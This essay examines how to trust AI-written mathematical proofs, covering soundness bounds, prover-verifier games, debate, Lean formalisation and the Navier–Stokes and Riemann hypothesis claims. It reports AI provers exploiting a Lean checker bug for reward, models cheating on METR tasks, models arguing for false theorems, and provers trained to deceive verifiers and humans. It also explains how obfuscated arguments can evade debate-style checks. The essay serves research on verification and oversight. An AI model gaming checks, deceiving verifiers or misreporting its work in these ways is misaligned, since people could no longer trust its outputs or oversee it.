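| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 19 | 98% |

This can happen without anyone intending it. Tao connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He thinks generative AI is especially prone to it because these systems optimise for output that looks satisfactory. Without any training, resubmitting new proofs until one passes, as in the earlier retry formula, also selects for proofs with errors the checker misses.

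On problems the model can solve, training does less harm. Suppose that out of 100 proofs, 50 are correct, 47.5 contain errors the checker catches, and 2.5 contain only errors it misses. Training makes the correct proofs and the missed errors more common in the same proportion, so about 5 percent of the accepted proofs are wrong both before and after training. The danger is greatest on problems beyond the model's ability, which include many of the open problems people most want solved.

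AI graders have had weaknesses that a prover trained to pass them could learn to exploit. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then gave the same solutions to two AI models with a marking scheme and a correct solution. The AI graders inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20, often by giving credit for unjustified steps. Both are long out of date and newer graders are much better, but these two inflated the scores even though nobody had trained the models that wrote the solutions to impress them.

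Models will also argue for false theorems. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition problems to make the statements false but plausible, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29 percent of the time. A mathematician who tries to prove something false usually gets stuck, which is a useful warning that the user doesn't get when a model produces a finished argument anyway.

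*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could make Lean report success when its kernel had not checked a finished proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by rewarding proofs that Lean accepted, relied on the bug. The paper concludes that provers trained in this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to support a claim about every loophole, but they show that a trained prover can come to rely on a flaw in its checker.

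The same difficulty affects tests of AI systems outside mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the resulting figures robust. A tester can count such runs as successes, count them as failures or leave them out, and each choice measures something different. Someone relying on a proof checker should count every wrong proof that the checker accepts as a failure of the checker, whatever led the prover to write it.

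### A guarantee that covers every prover

Soundness avoids the problem by making no assumption about which errors a prover will make. A checking procedure has soundness error ε if, for every false claim and every strategy a prover might use,

Pr(the checker accepts) ≤ ε.

The probability in a soundness bound comes from the checker's own random choices, so the bound stays the same whichever wrong proofs the prover submits. It needs no track record, and it holds for a prover that has nothing to lose from a penalty. The false acceptance rate in earlier examples was an average over some collection of wrong proofs, so it changes when the collection changes.

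Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a simple example in the 1970s. A prover claims that multiplying two matrices A and B, square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, gives a third matrix C. Redoing the multiplication by the usual method takes about n³ steps. Freivalds' checker instead picks a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and works out Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr. It accepts if

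A(Br) = Cr.

If C is correct, the two sides always agree. For a wrong C, take

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), claimed C = (19 22; 43 51),

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. If the checker draws r = (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 51), so the checker rejects the claim. If it draws r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the error gets through. The four possible lists are equally likely, and the test catches the error in the two whose second bit is 1.

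No false claim can do better than that. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it d, in column j. The false claim passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one from d's row, which has the form

d·rⱼ + (a sum that doesn't involve rⱼ).

Suppose the checker has drawn every bit except rⱼ. The sum of the other terms is fixed, and because d isn't zero, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total. At most one of the two values can make the total zero, so the false claim passes with probability at most 1/2. Twenty tests with fresh random bits reduce this to at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the twenty tests take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for the full multiplication.

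The bound holds even if the prover is malicious, far more intelligent than the checker and fully informed about the method. Repeated attempts also help the prover little. If 50 false claims each face 20 fresh tests, the chance that any gets through is at most about 1 in 21,000.

The checker must choose its random bits after the prover has fixed C. The argument above assumes D is fixed before the checker draws r, and a prover that had r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes. A checker that reuses the same random bits, or draws them predictably, loses the guarantee without any visible sign.

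Random spot checks of an ordinary proof are much weaker than Freivalds' test. If one entry in a matrix of a million is wrong, checking one random entry has a one in a million chance of finding it. Freivalds' test finds it at least half the time, because it checks the sum of a random selection of entries from every row. A referee who picks one random page of a 200-page paper has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the only faulty page, and might miss the fault even then. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten so that reading a few random places exposes errors with high probability, but prose proofs aren't written in that form. Even Freivalds' test doesn't check whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

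### Training a prover to be checkable

Most mathematical arguments have no equivalent of Freivalds' test, so AI researchers have tried to train checkers that hold up against hostile provers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this on grade-school word problems with known answers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

The game has a large model as prover and a much smaller one as verifier. In each round, the researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then train the prover in two roles. They reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. They train the next round's verifier on the sneaky solutions that fooled the previous one.

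Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. Training in the game made helpful solutions easier for people to judge but sneaky ones harder, so practice at deceiving a small AI model also made the prover better at deceiving humans.

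The game doesn't guarantee soundness, because the verifier learns from the sneaky provers it was trained against, and a stronger one might find convincing errors that they didn't. The training also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise there is no way to tell which prover to reward. And a word problem takes only a few lines to solve, so there are few steps where an error could go unnoticed.

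Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* extended the idea to games in which a weak verifier questions one or more stronger provers. This brings the training closer to the interactive protocols that computer scientists can prove sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applied the approach to competition proofs. DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had marked, then trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. A verifier can give the right mark while reporting an error that isn't there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check the errors the verifier reported. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

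DeepSeek says the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. That is strong evidence that training against a verifier can produce correct proofs. It is weaker evidence about the false acceptance rate on research problems, where a prover rewarded by the same verifier may have no correct proof. DeepSeek's design doesn't include a prover rewarded for being wrong, so it doesn't show how high that rate could get.

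### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

In the games above, the verifier has to find the flaw itself. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), gives that job to a second AI system as capable as the prover. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, divided into ten parts with ten sections each and ten steps in each section. The second system names the part it believes is wrong, then the section, then the step. The verifier reads ten part summaries, ten section summaries and ten steps, 30 items in all, and then checks the disputed step closely.

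This works if the opponent knows where the error is, because it can then lead the judge to the error even if the prover has buried it in a long text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler form of debate on questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. The debaters could quote from the story, but in a dispute over a new proof, the opponent may have nothing so decisive to point to.

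Barnes and Christiano described the resulting difficulty in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020), after trials with human debaters. A prover can offer a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if the opponent is confident that the conclusion is false. If one of 100 lemmas is wrong and all of them look fine, an opponent who guesses will pick a sound one 99 times out of 100, and the judge will see the prover defend it successfully. The judge can't reject every argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, because that rule would also reject correct arguments.

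*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. It replaces the opponent with an estimator, which no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

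In the example of 100 lemmas, the estimator could give each lemma a 99 percent chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of being right, so the judge has good reason not to accept it. A prover with a sound argument can show that the estimates are too low by proving lemmas of its choice, but a prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is can't reliably do that.

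Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Long proofs seem a poor fit for this condition because every step is necessary. In the example, lowering each lemma's probability by one percentage point takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. The estimates would have to be accurate to about one part in 10,000 to keep the conclusion's probability near 99 percent. An argument with several independent routes to the same conclusion would be more stable, but mathematicians rarely write proofs that way. The result also assumes that training finds good strategies for both sides and that the judge can decide the smallest claims correctly.

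### What the kernel leaves to readers

A formal proof removes much of the difficulty, because nobody has to guess which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. Apart from kernel bugs like the one behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended one.

Even careful people produce mismatches fairly often. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers. Mathematicians on the team reviewed each one by hand. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes, checked the models' reports, and found that 11 of the 50 statements were wrong. These were the easier cases, since the team left out most papers whose statements need definitions that Mathlib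 lacks. Nobody has reported another mistake since the team corrected and released the set.

The audit also found theorems in seven of the published papers that were false as written because assumptions were missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds an always positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, but the paper doesn't require the size ℓ to be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. A human reader supplies the missing condition without noticing, but in Lean somebody has to write it down, and a prover may exploit whatever they wrote.

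Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such defects on a larger scale by running automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks for AI provers. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in about 400 cases the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These numbers aren't error rates, because several versions contain the same problems and many warnings may be harmless.

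The kinds of defect are more informative. One linear algebra exercise left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. The Lean version of another problem kept an inequality but dropped the question of when its two sides are equal. Some statements had assumptions that contradicted each other, so the theorem was true only because it applied to nothing. Others went wrong because a formula that looks exactly like the one in a textbook can mean something else under Lean's arithmetic conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

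Such defects can make provers look better or worse than they are. If the formal statement is weaker than the original, proving it is easier, and if it is false, nobody can prove it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition-level problems, and found that the formal and informal statements differed in more than half. Among systems that had to read each problem in English, translate it and prove it, the best accuracy was 40 percent on the original set and 70 percent on the paper's corrected version.

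These were honest errors by people writing problems. When a prover chooses its own formal statement and earns a reward if Lean accepts the proof, training favours statements that are easy to prove, and a slightly weaker theorem is usually easier. The best precaution is for somebody else to set the statement before the prover starts, as in Morrison's arrangement of two files. LeanEval, the public leaderboard that hosts the *Annals* statements, does this, and its software checks each submitted proof against the set statement and allows no extra axioms. Browning and colleagues report that it had accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements by 2 October 2026.

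The Lean statement could match statement C of the official Navier–Stokes prize problem perfectly and still not settle the question that interests most specialists. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports OpenAI's claim that its result establishes statements C and D, which ask for a flow that breaks down and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force, which remains open. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* in Scientific American calls the route through the forced version a controversial loophole, though one that seems to qualify for the prize.

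### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who had tried to learn from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper said it was very hard to follow, though they believed the proof was technically correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". Because the paper is so hard to referee, readers may be tempted to treat the accompanying Lean proof as a check of the text.

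*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why that is a mistake. When people ask an AI system to translate a written proof into Lean, it typically writes some code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. This tests whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can only succeed by finding a different one.

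They illustrate this with a deliberately wrong proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The wrong proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have accepted a false factorisation.

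The comparison of OpenAI's paper and Lean code mentioned earlier describes two differences between them. One is in a lemma about functions F that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. An operation N differentiates F in a fixed direction, and the lemma bounds the result of undoing N, written N⁻¹F, and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest statement in the Lean code uses the first m + 5, so it is weaker.

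The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up F. Undoing N can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|. A bound on the first s derivatives of F makes the waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻ˢ. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the proof therefore needs the sum over all frequencies of

(1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − s)

to be finite, which in two dimensions requires the exponent to be below −2. The paper takes s = m + 4, so the exponent is −3. The Lean code takes s = m + 5, so it is −4. Both sums are finite, and the paper's short calculation is a standard one that appears to be right. But the reason to believe the stronger bound is that calculation, which Lean didn't check.

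The other difference is larger and concerns a passage where the paper compares two solutions of the equations and bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends on the local size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses a different argument that avoids a theorem the paper cites from the literature. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare. If this passage had contained a mistake, Lean could still have accepted the code.

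Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, and that OpenAI confirmed it. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the differences in about three minutes. So AI models may be useful for this kind of comparison, at least when someone already suspects a particular passage. OpenAI's suggestion that its models found two proofs is plausible, but it implies that the Lean code doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the papers, which could mean only the final theorems and not the arguments for them.

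Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper's proof is correct. They have documented two mismatches in a very long argument, and nobody knows how much of the rest differs. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in all cases. This result applies to a translator that must handle every possible text. People can still compare one paper with one Lean file, though the work is slow.

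Someone who wants to use a lemma from the paper should use the version in the Lean code. In the wallpaper example, this means assuming m + 5 derivatives. If the code has no matching lemma, a referee needs to check the paper's argument like any other. An AI system could turn the Lean proof back into prose that is closer to what Lean checked, but someone would still have to confirm that the prose version was accurate.

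### Looking for the worst rate

Checkers without a soundness guarantee need a harder test than planted mistakes. An organiser can freeze the checker, including its model version, instructions, tools and time limit, then let a prover train against a copy and measure how high the false acceptance rate goes. The prover should not have access to the checker that people rely on, so that the test doesn't train a prover to pass that checker.

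Most of the test problems should be false statements, such as true theorems with a necessary condition removed. If a knowledgeable person has confirmed a counterexample to each statement, any proof of one that the checker accepts must be wrong, and nobody needs to referee it. The set should also include wrong proofs of true theorems, because those make up most of the errors in Lamport's count. Experts have to referee these, so there will be fewer of them.

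The organiser measures how often the checker accepts wrong proofs, using both honest and planted errors. The organiser then rewards the prover whenever the copy of the checker accepts a wrong proof, and measures the rate again on problems the prover hasn't seen. The report should give the rate at several levels of effort. If a checker accepts 5 percent of honest errors, 20 percent after the prover has made 1,000 attempts to fool it and 60 percent after 100,000, the useful number is 60 percent, and more attempts may raise it further. The report should also give the share of correct proofs that the checker accepts, because a checker that rejected everything would never accept a wrong proof.

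Testing gives only a lower limit on the worst rate at which the checker could accept wrong proofs. If the checker accepts none of 300 wrong proofs from the trained prover, the organiser can be 95 percent confident that it would accept fewer than about 1 percent of that prover's wrong proofs. A stronger prover, or the same one with more training, might get a much larger share accepted. No test of this kind can establish an upper limit for every prover, as Freivalds' bound does.

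If the developer trained the prover against the same checker or a similar one, the worst rate is the safer assumption, though even that may be too low. If the developer used a very different checker, the true rate is probably between the worst rate and the rate for honest errors. Developers know which checkers they trained against and could name them when they release a proof.

Someone other than the checker's vendor should run the test. The organiser should publish the rates but send the examples that the checker wrongly accepted privately to its developers, because a public list would help provers as much as readers. After the developers repair the checker, the organiser has to train the prover again, since retesting on the old examples shows only that the old gaps are closed.

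Formal proofs need a version of the test for the people who read the statements. An organiser can take 50 theorems, secretly weaken the Lean statements of 20 by dropping a case or adding an assumption, and ask the usual reviewers which ones match the prose. If the reviewers miss six of the 20, they accept about 30 percent of weakened statements, however reliable the kernel is. An AI system can then try to write weakened statements that the same reviewers are more likely to miss.

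## Deciding when to rely on a proof before experts agree

Even a well-tested check leaves some doubt about a proof, and mathematicians have usually dealt with it by waiting. In the meantime, more people read the proof, other authors build on its lemmas, and someone may notice that a consequence contradicts a known result. Anyone who needs the theorem soon has to decide how much of this scrutiny to wait for.

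### Perelman and Mochizuki

Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three papers containing a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old claim about which three-dimensional spaces are equivalent to a sphere. He never submitted them to a journal, and they left out a lot of detail. Three pairs of mathematicians worked through the papers and wrote accounts hundreds of pages long. They found gaps but filled them using Perelman's own methods. By 2006 most experts accepted the proof.

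In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. The papers run to more than 500 pages and use a theory he had developed largely alone. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix discussed the proof with him for several days and concluded that an essential step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, had no valid proof. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A Kyoto journal where he was chief editor published the papers in 2021, after he had recused himself from the decision. Most number theorists outside his circle still don't accept the proof.

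Perelman's proof won acceptance in about four years, but Mochizuki's still hasn't won it after fourteen. Perelman built on methods that many geometers already knew, so several teams could reconstruct his argument separately. Few people outside Kyoto have spent the time needed to learn Mochizuki's theory. Mochizuki's case also shows that waiting stops helping when readers can't agree on whether an objection is right.

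### How much a quiet year is worth

Suppose a new proof has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, readers have a 20 percent chance of finding the error each month. Out of 1,000 such proofs, 100 are wrong. After a year, readers will have missed the errors in about 7 of those (100 × 0.8¹²), leaving 907 proofs with no known error, including the 900 correct ones. The chance that a proof is wrong when no one has found an error in it after a year is therefore 7/907, or about 0.8 percent.

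If few people are reading, the monthly chance of finding an error might be 0.2 percent. About 98 of the 100 wrong proofs then get through the year, and the doubt is still 9.8 percent. At that rate it would take about 111 years to bring the doubt down to 0.8 percent. In general, if w is the initial chance that the proof is wrong and q is the monthly chance of finding an existing error, the doubt after n clean months is

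w(1 − q)ⁿ / (w(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − w).

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If half of the possible errors are easy to find and half are hard, experts soon find any easy ones, and waiting longer reveals little more.

| Monthly chance of finding an existing error | Doubt after one clean year | Doubt after two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| 39% for easy errors, 1% for hard ones | 4.7% | 4.2% |

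The average monthly chance starts at 20 percent in both the first and last rows, but the doubt after a year is six times as high in the last row. Voevodsky's faulty lemma was a hard-to-find error of this kind. An adversarial prover's mistakes are also more likely to be hard to find, so a year in which no one finds an error is weaker evidence for its proofs.

A paper's age is weak evidence about q. Better evidence comes from named people who state which parts they have read, and from later papers that would have exposed a false lemma.

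### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He did not release a conventional paper. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) describes the release as 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments, containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. At ten pages an hour, reading it would take 25,000 hours, or about 96 years for a volunteer who gives five hours a week.

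Stepanov's method, an older technique, proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that have a zero repeated many times at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The note outlines a way to imitate one through a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that carry functions from one symmetry group to another. Alpöge credits Claude with this idea. Experts could not make sense of the outline, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

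In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on his Xena blog eight days before the announcement, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, answered all four and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a significant proof usually takes months.

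| Question | What people did | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition before the proof existed | A prover that chooses an easier theorem |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken files |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the final theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib | Altered definitions hidden in the archive |
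| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels checked the exported proof | Invalid steps, or a bug in one kernel |

Mathlib's definition is short enough to read. It states that, for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a value there, so the definition excludes that point too. Maier also reports that volunteers combined the proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a useful test of the definition, because a misstated hypothesis would probably not have led to the right inequality.

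Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had worried about OpenAI's unchecked results, did much of the early work. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists what he had found by the evening of 20 November. Every file compiled without errors, and the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library. The five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion. Lean's own kernel rechecked each compiled file, and nanoda checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. The export contains only the proof and can't run code, so a malicious program in the source files could not interfere with nanoda's check.

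The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the kernel had not finished checking it by the morning of 22 November. The statement may refer to the kernel's earlier check of each compiled file. The discrepancy matters little, because four other kernels had accepted the full export by then. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

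Two of those four kernels, con-leche and con-ron, are less independent than they look. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains that Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, along with a proof that anything con-leche accepts is consistent with standard set theory. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-ron is an AI translation of con-leche into another programming language, which de Moura (2026) recommends as protection against faults in Lean's compiler. Claude therefore helped write the Riemann proof and two of its checkers. But a weakness in con-leche would not have been enough to get a false proof accepted, because nanoda and lean4lean also had to accept it.

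Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. The proof could also fail to establish the Riemann hypothesis if number theorists have overlooked a mistake in Mathlib's definition, but that definition is one of the most closely read in the library. Before the joint statement, James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent. Sutherland later told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero.

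Few Lean proofs get this much attention. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had systematically run his tests on OpenAI's October results. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in that release and confirming that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand any of them. This check is better evidence that the proofs compile and are valid than that each theorem is the one the paper announces.

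### A rival draft and faster readers

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft for months. In a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad called it credible and without major gaps.

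About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). If those problems are real, AI-assisted readers found in hours what a specialist had not found in months. A month without reported problems would then be stronger evidence that a proof is correct than it used to be, at least when many people check the proof with AI models. But the reports could be mistaken, and Masullo himself had said that the draft wasn't ready to submit.

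### What the Clay Institute waits for

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute requires both a two-year wait after publication in a qualifying outlet and general acceptance of the result by mathematicians. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, the day after the joint statement.

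Alpöge plans a proper write-up, but the two years probably won't start until he or someone else publishes one. The institute has been somewhat flexible about where a proof first appears. Perelman only posted his papers online, but the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, after other mathematicians had published full accounts of the proof.

The two-year wait would provide little assurance without the requirement of general acceptance. In the earlier example with a 0.2 percent monthly chance of finding an error, two years without a reported error only reduce the probability that the proof is wrong from 10 to 9.6 percent. General acceptance is a better test because it requires people to have examined the proof.

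These rules suit an institute that awards a million dollars once and would be embarrassed to ask for it back. The institute loses almost nothing by waiting. Waiting would delay a number theorist whose next paper depends on the hypothesis, and if the proof fails after the paper is out, they can add a footnote saying so.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

Human readers had already had a few weeks to read the ten results OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 reports on individual chapters of OpenAI's manuscript. None of the reports identified a substantive error in a main result that was confirmed and held up under further examination.

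The audit's origins call for some caution. Mikołaj Sienicki works at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology, and Krzysztof Sienicki gives his affiliation as a chair of theoretical physics at Naturally Intelligent Systems, which also published the ethics form the reviewers were asked to use. The two organised the review project, wrote some of the material they assess, and used AI to help write the audit. They disclose all this and say they are not independent of the reports. They also warn that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers, and that some reports include checks of constants and lemmas while others mainly cover the argument's structure or exposition. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one report each. The audit is most useful as a guide to what remains unchecked, and its favorable overall verdict adds only a little to the evidence from the Lean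 proofs.

One episode shows that objections need checking too. In an early report on Chapter 6, to which the Sienickis contributed, reviewers objected to what looked like a reversed condition in an argument about quantum games. The manuscript used a barred symbol for the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the meaning to the probability of success. The altered formula was wrong and even had a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

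The main reservation is about Chapter 8, which proves Ehrhart's conjecture, an upper limit on the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer recommended minor revisions, and another recommended major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error. The Lean proof gives good reason to believe the theorem if it is stated correctly in Lean, but as with the Navier–Stokes paper, it doesn't show that the compressed steps are correct.

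Later research supports some of the other results. Chapter 7 shows that it is hard to find even approximately the closest point of a high-dimensional grid to a given target. OpenAI's result covers approximations within a factor of n^(1/400), where n is the number of dimensions, and a later paper by Zhao Song raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). For a million dimensions, those factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. An algorithm that always got within 1.04 times the shortest distance would also get within 5.6 times, so if the looser task is hard, the stricter one must be too. If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, and the conclusion would still hold if OpenAI's proof contained a mistake.

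Independent work supports only part of the claim in Chapter 4. OpenAI disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebraic object determines the group it came from, by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. S. Zhou independently found a pair. One pair is enough to disprove the conjecture, but someone who needs the infinite family still depends on OpenAI's proof. Zhou also disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two results may share errors even though they came from separate projects.

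Sienicki and Sienicki describe confidence as cumulative, built from

generation + formal checking + human reconstruction + independent reuse + public correction.

The list is a sensible reminder of what to look for, but readers shouldn't take the plus signs literally. Generating a proof adds no evidence that it is correct. A formal check alone can remove nearly all doubt about a theorem, while ten papers that cite it without testing it may remove none.

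### Truth and understanding

Supporters of formal proof can argue that nobody needs to wait to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The joint statement came a day after the release, and a third year of reading would be unlikely to reveal a gap that several kernels had missed. Hindustan Times says the Lean check is as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now. This argument is persuasive when people have answered all four of Buzzard's questions, but much weaker for a Lean file that has only compiled on its author's computer.

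The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take the other side in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Readers of a traditional proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because they could in principle work through the proof themselves, but nobody can work through 17 million lines of code.

This is not a very strong argument about truth. Most people who rely on Perelman's theorem haven't read his proof or any of the longer accounts, so they have to trust those who have. Someone who doubts Alpöge can run the kernels without trusting him, but they still have to trust the people who wrote the kernels.

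De Toffoli and Duede's argument about understanding is stronger. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's theorems cover the zeta function and a related family called Dirichlet L-functions, but number theorists also want the hypothesis proved for many other functions, so someone has to understand the method to learn whether it extends to those.

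Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the mathematics, so he would probably fail Tao's test of giving an expert-level talk on the result. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Delay would have given Alpöge time to learn and shorten the argument, but it would also have kept other experts from starting on the same work. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers began writing shorter versions within days.

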